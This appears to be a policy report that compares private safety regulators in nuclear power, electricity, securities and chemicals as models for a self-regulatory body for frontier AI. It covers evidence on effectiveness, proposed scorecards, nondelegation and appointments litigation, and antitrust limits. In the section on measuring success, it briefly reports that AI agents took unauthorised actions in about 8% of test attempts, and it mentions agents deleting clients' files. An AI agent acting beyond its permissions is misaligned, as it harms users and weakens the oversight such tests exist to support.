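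Madoff was harder to catch because he ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, and FINRA had no authority over investment advisers. FINRA or its predecessor had examined his brokerage at least every other year for two decades, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, but the advisory business was on a separate floor and had separate bank accounts. FINRA's examiners also relied almost entirely on what firms told them, and the committee found no sign that anyone had warned FINRA about him. The SEC did have authority over advisers but missed the fraud too, and its internal watchdog criticised it for this, according to American Banker's *Finra Reforms Urged to Catch Scammers*.

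An AI regulator could repeat both mistakes. Hassabis's review would have no authority over models a company uses only internally, just as FINRA had none over Madoff's advisory business. And examiners who test whatever version a company provides are trusting that company much as FINRA trusted Madoff's paperwork. FINRA's committee recommended checking firms' data against outside sources. An AI regulator could similarly compare a company's account of its training runs with the records of the business that supplied the computers.

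Ordinary misconduct is common in the industry as well. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examines the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. Seven percent had a record of misconduct, and the share exceeded 15% at some of the largest firms. About a third of these advisers were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but many soon found work at another firm.

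These figures show that many known offenders have stayed in the business despite mandatory membership, thousands of examinations a year and the regulator's power to expel people. The true rate could be higher, because the records leave out complaints that brokers had erased. The figures do not prove that a public agency would have done better, because no comparable group of brokers worked under one.

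### The three records compared

The table lists the main dates. The NERC and FINRA columns begin with the events that led to each body's founding, but both gained much of their power later.

| | INPO | NERC | FINRA and its predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Blackout, November 1965 | Wall Street crash, October 1929 |
| Founded | December 1979 | June 1968 | 1939 |
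| First rules or inspections | Plant evaluations by about 1981 | Voluntary operating rules soon after founding | 1939 |
| Rules legally binding | Never | June 2007 | 1939 for members; compulsory membership from 1983 |
| Who can punish | Peers and the insurer apply pressure; the NRC can fine or close a plant | NERC and FERC, with fines | FINRA and the SEC, with fines and expulsion |
| A slow case | Peach Bottom: over three years from first reports to new management | Cold weather: 146 months from the 2011 failures to a rule in force | Expungement: 70 months from consultation to a rule in force |
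| A serious miss | Davis-Besse, 2002 | Power plants unprepared for the 2021 storm | Madoff, exposed in December 2008, and Stanford, shut down in February 2009 |

INPO was the quickest to start because it did not wait for a law. It could manage without one because utilities had other strong reasons to obey it and the NRC already existed. NERC also started without a law, but companies could ignore its rules with few consequences, and after 35 years it needed Congress to make them mandatory.

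### Does frontier AI meet the same conditions?

The oil spill commission warned against copying INPO wholesale. Nuclear plants stand on fixed sites and use a few well-known designs, while drilling companies keep moving to new places with new equipment. Oil companies also worried about revealing trade secrets to competitors and breaking antitrust law. The commission wanted a new safety body separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, but in 2011 the industry created its Center for Offshore Safety inside that institute.

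The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's private regulator, benefited from shared liability, a small number of firms, stable technology and a strong public regulator. Of these conditions, only the small number of firms clearly applies to frontier AI.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damage from a reactor accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute. Devanney, a blogger who criticizes nuclear regulation, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with the creation of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The fear of losing public support probably mattered at least as much, but the law gave each utility a financial reason to care about the others' safety.

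Suppose, with invented numbers, that five AI companies each have a 2% chance per year of causing a $10 billion accident, and that good inspections would halve that risk. If each company pays for its own accidents, it gains nothing directly by making a rival safer. If all five share the costs equally through a liability pool, each pays $2 billion per accident, so halving one company's risk saves each of the others an expected $20 million a year. But the pool also reduces what a company can expect to save by halving its own risk, from $100 million a year to $20 million. A liability pool gives companies a reason to inspect each other, but without inspections it could make them all more careless.

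AI developers have no such pool. They share some of the political consequences of an accident, since the White House asked six companies to sign its safety accord after a summer of incidents at only some of those companies. But they compete for the same customers, unlike most utilities in 1979. When the government forced Anthropic's models off the market in June, the company's rivals could keep selling theirs. Congress could create a pool by statute, and insurers could make cover depend on inspections.

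Thomas expects an AI regulator to have about a dozen members, fewer than INPO's 22 and far fewer than the 4,895 brokerage firms that FINRA oversaw at the end of 2008. A dozen chief executives could fit in one room and hear each other's grades. The difficulty is with companies that don't join. Thomas accepts that a determined user will be able to reach foreign models whatever the rules are, and open-weight developers may see no reason to take part.

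INPO now has a similar problem with newcomers. Nine companies are taking part in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to a framework designed around larger reactors. Start-ups have not yet seen the savings that persuaded established utilities, and some regard INPO as more red tape.

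**Stable technology.** Frontier AI changes far too quickly to meet this condition. An INPO inspector can compare a reactor with dozens of similar ones and with decades of operating data. If an AI regulator inspected each company every two years, a company that launches a model every four months would release six between visits. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that certifying a system at one moment does not work if it changes before the next measurement. Parts of INPO's method would still work for AI, such as continuous monitoring, inspectors on loan from other companies and fast, anonymous accident reports, but a fixed standard that takes NERC's drafters a year to revise would not.

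**A strong public regulator.** All three private bodies are backed by a public agency with legal power and staff who know the industry. In 2004, the SEC started a voluntary programme for supervising large investment banks that left much of the risk assessment to the banks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

The US government has shown that it can stop an AI release, but it has done so with export controls and informal pressure. CAISI has about a tenth of INPO's budget and no power to license models. Participants in a February 2026 roundtable at the Center on Global Energy Policy said that developments over the past year had challenged the independence of even an established regulator, the NRC. If a private AI body took over most of the testing before CAISI had grown, the government might never develop the skill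 to step in when that body failed.

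## How is the success of self-regulation measured?

Nobody can say how much INPO improved nuclear safety, because every American plant took part. The chemical industry is easier to study because only some companies joined its safety programme, Responsible Care, and federal law made both members and non-members report toxic emissions and serious accidents. Economists have found that membership probably reduced accidents but did not reduce pollution, and may have increased it. When the programme began to require outside certification, neither result changed measurably.

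### Why a track record is hard to read

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary body, so its members may differ from other companies before it does anything. Suppose five careful AI developers with two incidents a year each form a body, and five careless ones with six each stay out. The members will have a third as many incidents as the non-members even if the body does nothing. If companies with bad records join to improve their image, the same comparison will make the body look less effective than it is.

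Counts of violations are also ambiguous, as with FINRA's few sanctions against investment bankers. A body that never inspects anyone finds no violations, and one that doubles its inspections will probably report more of them even if conduct improves.

Disasters are harder to hide, but they are so rare that a regulator's effect on them is hard to measure. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance per year of causing a major accident, and a good regulator would halve that chance. Researchers would need nearly 4,700 company-years of data with the regulator, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a standard statistical test. A dozen developers would take about 390 years to produce each set.

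Near misses are a more useful measure than disasters because they happen more often. In July, AI agents took unauthorised actions in about 8% of the test attempts that Britain's AI Security Institute ran over four days. If a safeguard cut that rate to 4%, about 550 attempts with it and 550 without it would be enough to show the difference. Running them would take roughly five weeks at the institute's pace. But fewer near misses of one kind do not guarantee fewer disasters of another. For example, a model that stays inside its test environment might still help someone make a biological weapon.

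Comparing members of a voluntary programme with non-members can't show what a new law would have achieved, because both groups are subject to existing law. If the programme leads legislators not to pass a stricter law, the comparison misses the harm that law would have prevented.

### What Responsible Care asked of companies

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

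The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases without naming an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

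The numbers of rules written, practices adopted and audits completed are measures of activity. They are easy to count, and the private body largely controls them. The public cares about harm, such as pounds of poison released or workers killed, which can get worse while activity increases. The scores for AI companies' 2023 pledges mostly measured activity.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of factories' reported emissions. Their sample had 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its reported emissions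 were above or below the prediction.

The companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that did not, as well as larger, better known and more concentrated in dirty lines of business. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points from its late-1980s level, while members' rate rose by less than 2.

Total toxic emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and the association could truthfully have advertised this as progress under Responsible Care. Without the comparison group, nobody would have known that its members were not leading the improvement. But King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped in a way the comparison misses, by turning campaigners' attention towards companies outside it and so pushing them to cut their emissions faster.

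The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. In a second test, which followed each company over time, the gap in members' scores was no longer statistically significant. That test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The output figures were also poor, because companies filled in the federal form inconsistently. A plant whose production had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

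Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem of who joins. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, and looked for factors that influenced a company's decision to join but would not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure does not directly reduce emissions at Dow's plant in Louisiana.

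With this method, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to losing more than three years of reductions. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no average difference in pollution per worker, with increases of 7% to 9% in only a few versions of the analysis. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither the draft nor the later paper found that members improved on average.

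### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists found much better results for safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. The law required companies to report these accidents.

In the slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, economists compare plants whose owners joined a self-regulation programme with other plants. Members' plants had more accidents, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12, but members ran more dangerous operations. After allowing for plant size, pollution, past inspections and the decision to join, the economists estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%.

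That estimate is probably too high. It implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, almost four times the rate at other plants. The same model gives a higher rate, 6.70 per 100 plants, for the accidents most closely related to the codes, which is impossible because these are a subset of all accidents. The main result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers normally use, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

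A different method, which matches each member plant with a similar non-member plant, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30%. Even that reduction would save about $180 million a year. Responsible Care probably made plants somewhat safer, but nobody has measured the size of the effect well.

### Why the two results differ

An explosion wrecks a company's plant, injures its workers and raises its insurance costs. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that companies can prevent many accidents fairly cheaply if senior managers pay attention, and that the programme made them do so. Chief executives had to sign the annual reports, and those from leading companies pressed those from lagging companies at quarterly meetings. By contrast, cutting pollution usually required new equipment, and several of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company gained little by releasing less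 of them.

The data may explain part of the difference. King and Lenox suggest that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. Companies have less room for judgement in reporting deaths than in reporting emissions.

A private AI body would probably show a similar split. Developers already lose customers when an agent deletes a client's files, so shared advice on preventing this should spread easily. They lose much less when a model gives a stranger slightly better instructions for making a toxin, and a thorough safeguard against this may cost them money. Good results on the first problem would be poor evidence about the second, so the body should report results on each separately.

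### What outside certification changed

The programme's defenders answered critics mainly with measures of activity. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), one defender cited a modernised management system, a new security programme with outside verification, and recognition at a United Nations summit. From 2005, members also needed certification from an outside auditor.

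Two studies found no clear benefit from adding outside certification to voluntary programmes, although Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had warned against relying on programmes without it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the introduction of certification and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

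Accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected. The emissions result is harder to dismiss. One possible reason for it is that an auditor can certify that a company has a procedure for setting targets without checking whether the targets are ambitious. Google's procedural audits of AI companies would have the same weakness.

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, one of the two researchers who first tested Responsible Care, lists impartial checks and coercion among the features of effective self-regulation. The coercion can come from campaign groups or from the threat of government regulation. Responsible Care added impartial checks, but an auditor's report changes little if nobody acts on it.

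### When do companies keep their promises?

Companies in many industries have promised to find and correct their own violations. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines which industrial plants subject to the US Clean Air Act kept this promise between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to keep it if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor records were less likely to keep it.

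The finding about threats seems to contradict the economic models of enforcement, in which the prospect of government action keeps a private body strict. Both can be right if a threat's effect depends on how it arises. A company that knows inspectors may visit at any time has a continuing reason to behave well. If it instead makes a promise to end a particular threat, it gets what it wanted as soon as it signs. The AI companies' September accord, which the White House requested, may be closer to such a promise.

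Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that plants that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards, and that regulators then inspected them less. The evidence was strong only for plants with clean records, so self-policing seems to work best where the public needs it least. Short says in Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* that activists, as well as regulators, can keep watch, providing "another set of eyeballs".

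Reviews of research on corporate misconduct weakly support the same conclusion. Ishwardat et al. (2024), in *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations*, combined 35 articles and found mixed results for sanctions and better results for inspections. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, pooled 58 studies of deterrence. Among strategies used alone, only regulatory policy, which they treated separately from laws and punishments, significantly deterred companies, and that result varied by type of study.

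Researchers agree more about inspection than about punishment. Responsible Care had no real sanctions whose effect could be studied. King and Lenox infer that sanctions are needed partly from the programme's failure on pollution and partly from INPO, which had a public regulator behind it. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution* similarly suggests that most companies' voluntary compliance may depend on someone coercing the few that free-ride. Responsible Care does seem to have reduced accidents without sanctions, but the law and insurers already made accidents expensive. Public regulators were active in all of these studies, so the findings support private bodies as an addition to public enforcement. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace it.

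### A scorecard for an AI body

Five measures would give outsiders a fair idea of how well a private AI body was doing. Each could mislead, so the body should not be the only one to calculate them.

| Figure | What a good score could hide | Who should publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Days from warning to binding rule | Warnings that nobody logged or that are still waiting | The supervisor, with a copy of every warning |
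| Share of frontier developers covered | A narrow definition of "frontier" | CAISI |
| Share of violations that outsiders found first | Outsiders' lack of access to the companies | Independent researchers, using the body's dated findings |
| Releases delayed or changed | Trivial changes and padded launch dates | The body, using launch dates filed before testing |
| Share of incidents disclosed on time | Incidents that a company missed or concealed | The public authority that receives the reports |

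One measure is the number of days the body takes to turn a warning into a rule. Suppose it receives ten warnings, turns six into rules within 30 days and leaves four unresolved for a year. If it averages only the finished cases, it can report a response time of 30 days, so it should also list the open warnings and their ages. The Stanford case showed that the count has to begin when a warning reaches any of the body's staff, not when senior managers see it. SAFA would have no supervisor to log warnings, so its members would have to agree to send copies to CAISI or a university.

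One measure is the share of developers covered, which depends on what is counted. In 1990 Responsible Care covered less than 9% of the chemical companies in King and Lenox's sample but about a third of the plants. An AI body with six of eight frontier developers could claim 75% coverage by counting developers, or 95% by counting users if the other two had few. If one of those two had published its model weights for anyone to download, neither figure would reflect it. CAISI should name the missing developers and use its own definition of the frontier, because a body that sets the definition can reach 100% by narrowing it.

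Dated lists of the violations found by the body and by outsiders would show who found each one first. They would also allow a rough estimate of how many remain hidden, using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the body finds 20 violations in a year and outsiders independently find 10, of which 5 are also on the body's list. The body has caught half of what the outsiders found, so it has probably caught about half of all violations, which makes the total about 40. If some violations are invisible to both groups, this estimate is too low. It still gives the public a better measure than the body's own count, which would fall if the body stopped looking.

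One measure is the number of releases delayed or changed. If there are none, the models may all be safe, the companies may have fixed them before submitting them, or the body may be too timid to object. A high number is not always good either, because a company could plan for an extra two weeks and then announce a "delay" that didn't disrupt its plans. For each release, the body should publish the original date, the actual date and the general type of problem, such as a weak safeguard against hacking. It can do this without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

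One measure is whether companies disclose incidents on time. If the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, the company benefits from looking less carefully. In the Medicare case, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI was slow to detect the breach or slow to report it. The authority should publish when each incident happened, when it was discovered and when the company reported it, and should include incidents it first learned of from victims or journalists.

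These figures would be more informative with something to compare them with. In their draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that nearly all companies in concentrated industries tend to join such programmes at the same time, which makes the programmes' effects hard to identify. The more companies an AI body covered, the fewer outsiders there would be for comparison. To address this, the body could collect a year of incident and near-miss data before its rules begin, then introduce a new requirement, such as unannounced inspections, at a randomly chosen half of its members. If near misses fell only at those companies, the inspections would probably be the cause.

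## Which laws would slow a private body down?

In the United States, a private body can make rules that bind companies only if a government agency oversees it and approves those rules. The Constitution sets no deadline for that approval. A voluntary body doesn't need approval, but it has no special protection from antitrust law. Under that law, rivals can share safety tests, but agreeing to delay products is risky. An act of Congress could remove most of these obstacles, but the body would have to wait for legislators to pass it.

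### Two coal cases

The private nondelegation doctrine limits how far the federal government can hand its powers to private parties. A private body may help regulate an industry only under a public agency that has authority over its work. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two Supreme Court decisions about coal.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their miners negotiate wages and hours that also bound smaller producers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let companies regulate competitors whose interests conflicted with theirs. Congress then amended the law so that boards of producers could propose minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement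 in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* in 1940.

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote rules that legally bound Meta, with no agency in between, they would be in much the same position as the large coal producers of 1936. Thomas's supervised SRO follows the 1940 model. As planned, SAFA would exercise no government power, so the doctrine would not apply to it.

The Court returned to the subject in 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private company estimates the costs of a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to decide what carriers must pay. Challengers said the FCC merely rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court upheld the arrangement because the estimates had no effect until the FCC approved them, however readily it did so.

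This helps anyone who wants a fast private regulator. The SEC can take 240 days to review a FINRA rule because Congress set that timetable, and Congress could give an AI supervisor ten days to approve a harder hacking test. But opponents are still pressing their case, and in August 2026 judges on the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, raised new questions about the FCC's oversight of the same fund, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Wary Again Of FCC's Control Over Subsidy Program*.

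### The horse-racing authority

The closest modern test of the doctrine comes from horse racing. In 2020 Congress authorised a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Horse owners and several states sued.

At first the FTC could check only whether a proposed rule was consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC answered that it had no power to question the authority's policy. The Fifth Circuit ruled in November 2022 that this limited review made the private body superior to the agency. Within six weeks, Congress amended the law as part of a large spending bill, giving the FTC the same power to change the authority's rules that the SEC has over FINRA's. A legislature can evidently fix the law governing a private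 regulator quickly when the change is small and a bill that has to pass is already under consideration.

The amendment settled the dispute over the authority's rules but not the one over enforcement. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held the enforcement provisions unconstitutional in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026). The provisions had let the authority investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises, impose fines and sue without the FTC's approval, all of which the court called executive functions.

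The FTC can reverse a fine afterwards, but Duncan thought that came too late. Penalties take effect at once unless a judge or the FTC suspends them, and a horse owner may settle for a lower fine instead of fighting the case. The authority fined one woman $55,000 and banned her from racing for four years. She appealed, but settled while an administrative law judge was reviewing her case.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, disagrees. In December 2025 it upheld the law for the second time, according to TDN's *Sixth Circuit Affirms HISA's Constitutionality A Second Time*. It reasoned that nobody has to bear a penalty without the chance of public review, and that the FTC could write rules requiring the authority to ask permission before enforcing anything.

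The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement between the two circuits. In October 2024 it suspended an earlier Fifth Circuit ruling against the authority's enforcement powers, according to Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*. In June 2025 it sent the cases back for the lower courts to reconsider in light of its decision in *Consumers' Research*. In September 2026 petitions from both circuits were pending, including one from the federal government defending the law.

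A private AI regulator could expect its litigation to last about as long as the horseracing authority's. TDN's 2025 article *Supreme Court, Citing Precedent It Just Issued Friday, Remands Three HISA-Related Cases* dates the first of those lawsuits to 2021 and estimates that another round of appeals could add a year or two. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is based in Texas, so it could bring a challenge in the circuit with the stricter view. But lawsuits do not necessarily stop a regulator from working: by June 2026 the racing authority had listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

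### When can a penalty take effect?

FINRA has faced a similar challenge from Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm that it tried to expel through a fast-track procedure. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm this way before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion from FINRA can shut a firm out of the whole securities industry, as the Cato Institute explains, so winning an appeal a year later would do little for a firm that had already closed.

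The court reached this view at a preliminary stage, in a case about expulsion, the heaviest penalty, and it did not stop FINRA from holding its hearing. An AI body could therefore probably order extra tests or impose a modest fine first and face review later, at least outside the Fifth Circuit. To bar a developer from the US market, it would probably have to wait for its supervisor to review the decision.

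The delay depends on how Congress arranges the supervision. In a hypothetical case, an AI body needs 30 days to investigate a developer and decide on a penalty, and its supervisor takes 10 days to handle each request.

- If the body acts alone and review comes afterwards, the penalty takes effect on day 30.
- If the supervisor has to approve the investigation, the demand for documents, the charge and the penalty, it takes effect on day 70.
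- If the supervisor can cancel any step while the work continues, and has to approve only the penalty, it takes effect on day 40.

The last arrangement might satisfy even the Fifth Circuit, which objected partly because the FTC could not overrule the authority's decisions. No court has ruled on such an arrangement for AI. The Cato Institute similarly suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for agency review and decide in advance whether a company may deploy a model with interim safeguards while it appeals.

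Forty days is still too long if a model is helping someone attack a hospital. It would be simpler to give emergency power to the supervisor, which could issue an order the same day on the experts' advice. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market in an evening, so government can already act quickly. It would still need technical evidence, which the private body could supply.

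### The president and the private board

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court gave supporters of a private regulator a new argument when it held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot prevent the president from removing FTC commissioners without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent Congress had relied on when designing independent agencies.

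The exceptions look narrow. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices do not carry executive power, but his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The same day, the Court ruled against the administration over its dismissal of a Federal Reserve official, but only because she had not had a chance to argue her case, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026). A new AI agency would be much more like the FTC than a central bank.

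Thomas concludes that a private board is now the best protection against sudden policy changes when a new president takes office. He would let only the board remove its members, and would give them staggered terms of more than four years so that their terms outlast a president's.

This protects the board's members better than it protects their decisions. The nondelegation doctrine requires an agency that can overrule the board, and after *Slaughter* the president can dismiss that agency's leaders. A president who wanted a favoured company's model on the market could not fire the board, but could have the agency reject the rule that blocked it. The board would still control what needs no approval, such as hiring experts, designing tests and publishing the results, so a president would at least have to overrule the experts in public.

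The appointment of the board's directors is also open to challenge. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, argues that directors of a private entity with government power must be appointed the same way as federal officers, which by default means nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. Confirming a whole board could take months, and directors who counted as federal officers might lose their protection from removal.

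The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument for the racing authority because it considered the authority private. It applied a test from a 1995 case about the railway company Amtrak, which treats a corporation as part of the government if a statute created it, it serves governmental objectives, and the government keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. In a second Amtrak case, in 2015, the Supreme Court also considered who defined the company's mission and supervised its budget.

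Congress would therefore have to give the supervisor enough control to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine while keeping the body private. If the government creates the body, chooses its board and runs its budget, a court may treat it as a public agency, and it would lose much of its independence. Thomas suggests that the statute could name the first independent directors and that the supervisor should approve the budget. Neither provision alone would make the body governmental under the 1995 test, but a challenger could cite either as evidence that it is.

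### What may rivals agree on?

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damage suffered.

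Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that AI companies could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter them. The fear is more reasonable for some activities than for others. If five companies develop a common test for hacking ability, or warn each other about a new attack, each can still decide what to sell and when. The antitrust risk is low as long as they don't discuss prices, launch dates or product plans.

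Existing law gives this kind of work some protection. Companies that form a joint research venture and notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days owe only single rather than triple damages if they lose an antitrust lawsuit over it. A similar law protects organisations that develop standards through open and balanced procedures, but not the companies that take part.

An agreement to delay products is much riskier legally because it restricts what customers can buy. Good intentions may not make it lawful. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and unsafe structures. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem and said that such arguments belonged in Congress. AI companies that agreed to pause training because racing is dangerous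 would be making a similar argument.

Rivals can also break the law by using a safety standard to exclude a competitor. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a widely adopted code for boilers. In 1971, Hydrolevel was selling a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer of such devices sat on the subcommittee that interpreted the code. He and its chairman arranged for an official-looking letter suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and the manufacturer's salesmen used it to discourage customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it.

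*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) involved the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. A proposal would have allowed plastic conduit, the tubing around electrical wires, in place of steel. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association that writes the code and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that Allied Tube, the steel company, could not escape liability by arguing that it was trying to influence government.

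Both cases are relevant to SAFA. A researcher on loan from one developer might interpret a test in a way that fails a rival's model, and SAFA could be liable. Or the founding members might, without good evidence that it is needed, adopt a safeguard that open-weight developers cannot install. The best defence is a fair process, with a balanced committee, written reasons and a right of appeal. These steps take time, so antitrust law pushes a private body towards some of the procedures that make agencies slow.

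### The suit over a slowdown

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Rivals do not normally break the law by expressing similar opinions, and companies are free to lobby together for a statute that would slow them all down. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend against, and each company's lawyers may now want to attend every safety meeting.

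Before the suit, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work does not need to wait for one. Altman is probably right about shared tests and incident warnings. A waiver makes more sense for a coordinated slowdown, which Hassabis also wants his standards body to be able to arrange.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to its panel of antitrust experts and published the answers as *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The panel includes former senior enforcers from seven administrations, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt Report* (2025), so its members know how the agencies tend to treat such agreements. Guidance would help most with cooperation that is already fairly safe legally, and it would not bind a judge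 hearing a private lawsuit about a pause.

The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves, but its encouragement does not protect them legally. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by saying that federal officials had known about it and gone along with it.

### Ways round the limits

Congress could solve most of these problems with a statute that creates a supervisor, makes membership compulsory and exempts safety coordination from antitrust claims. Lawfare suggests a narrower law, modelled on the antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cybersecurity threats. This law would protect a voluntary body without giving it power over non-members.

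The antitrust agencies can act without Congress. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. By May 2026 they had opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include AI safety. A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. The answer often takes months, but early in the COVID-19 pandemic the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within a week of receiving the necessary information.

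The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Thomas's stopgap, a voluntary agreement sponsored by the president, would give members a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under it. But the attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. When the government used such an agreement for medical supplies in 2020, it held a public meeting in May, and the agreement took effect in August.

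Federal agencies could also refuse to buy AI from companies that ignore approved standards. In July 2025 President Trump ordered them to buy only language models that met his administration's principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The White House budget office issued guidance in December and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing policies.

The table uses these precedents, and two others, as a rough guide to timing. The times for AI could differ a good deal.

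| Route | Precedent | Time | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute creating a supervised SRO | Horse racing, 2020 to 2022 | 18 months from enactment to the first rules in force | Every covered developer |
| General antitrust guidelines | Merger guidelines, 2022 to 2023 | 23 months from the first request for comments | Nobody |
| Justice Department letter on one plan | Pandemic cooperation, 2020 | A week to several months | Nobody |
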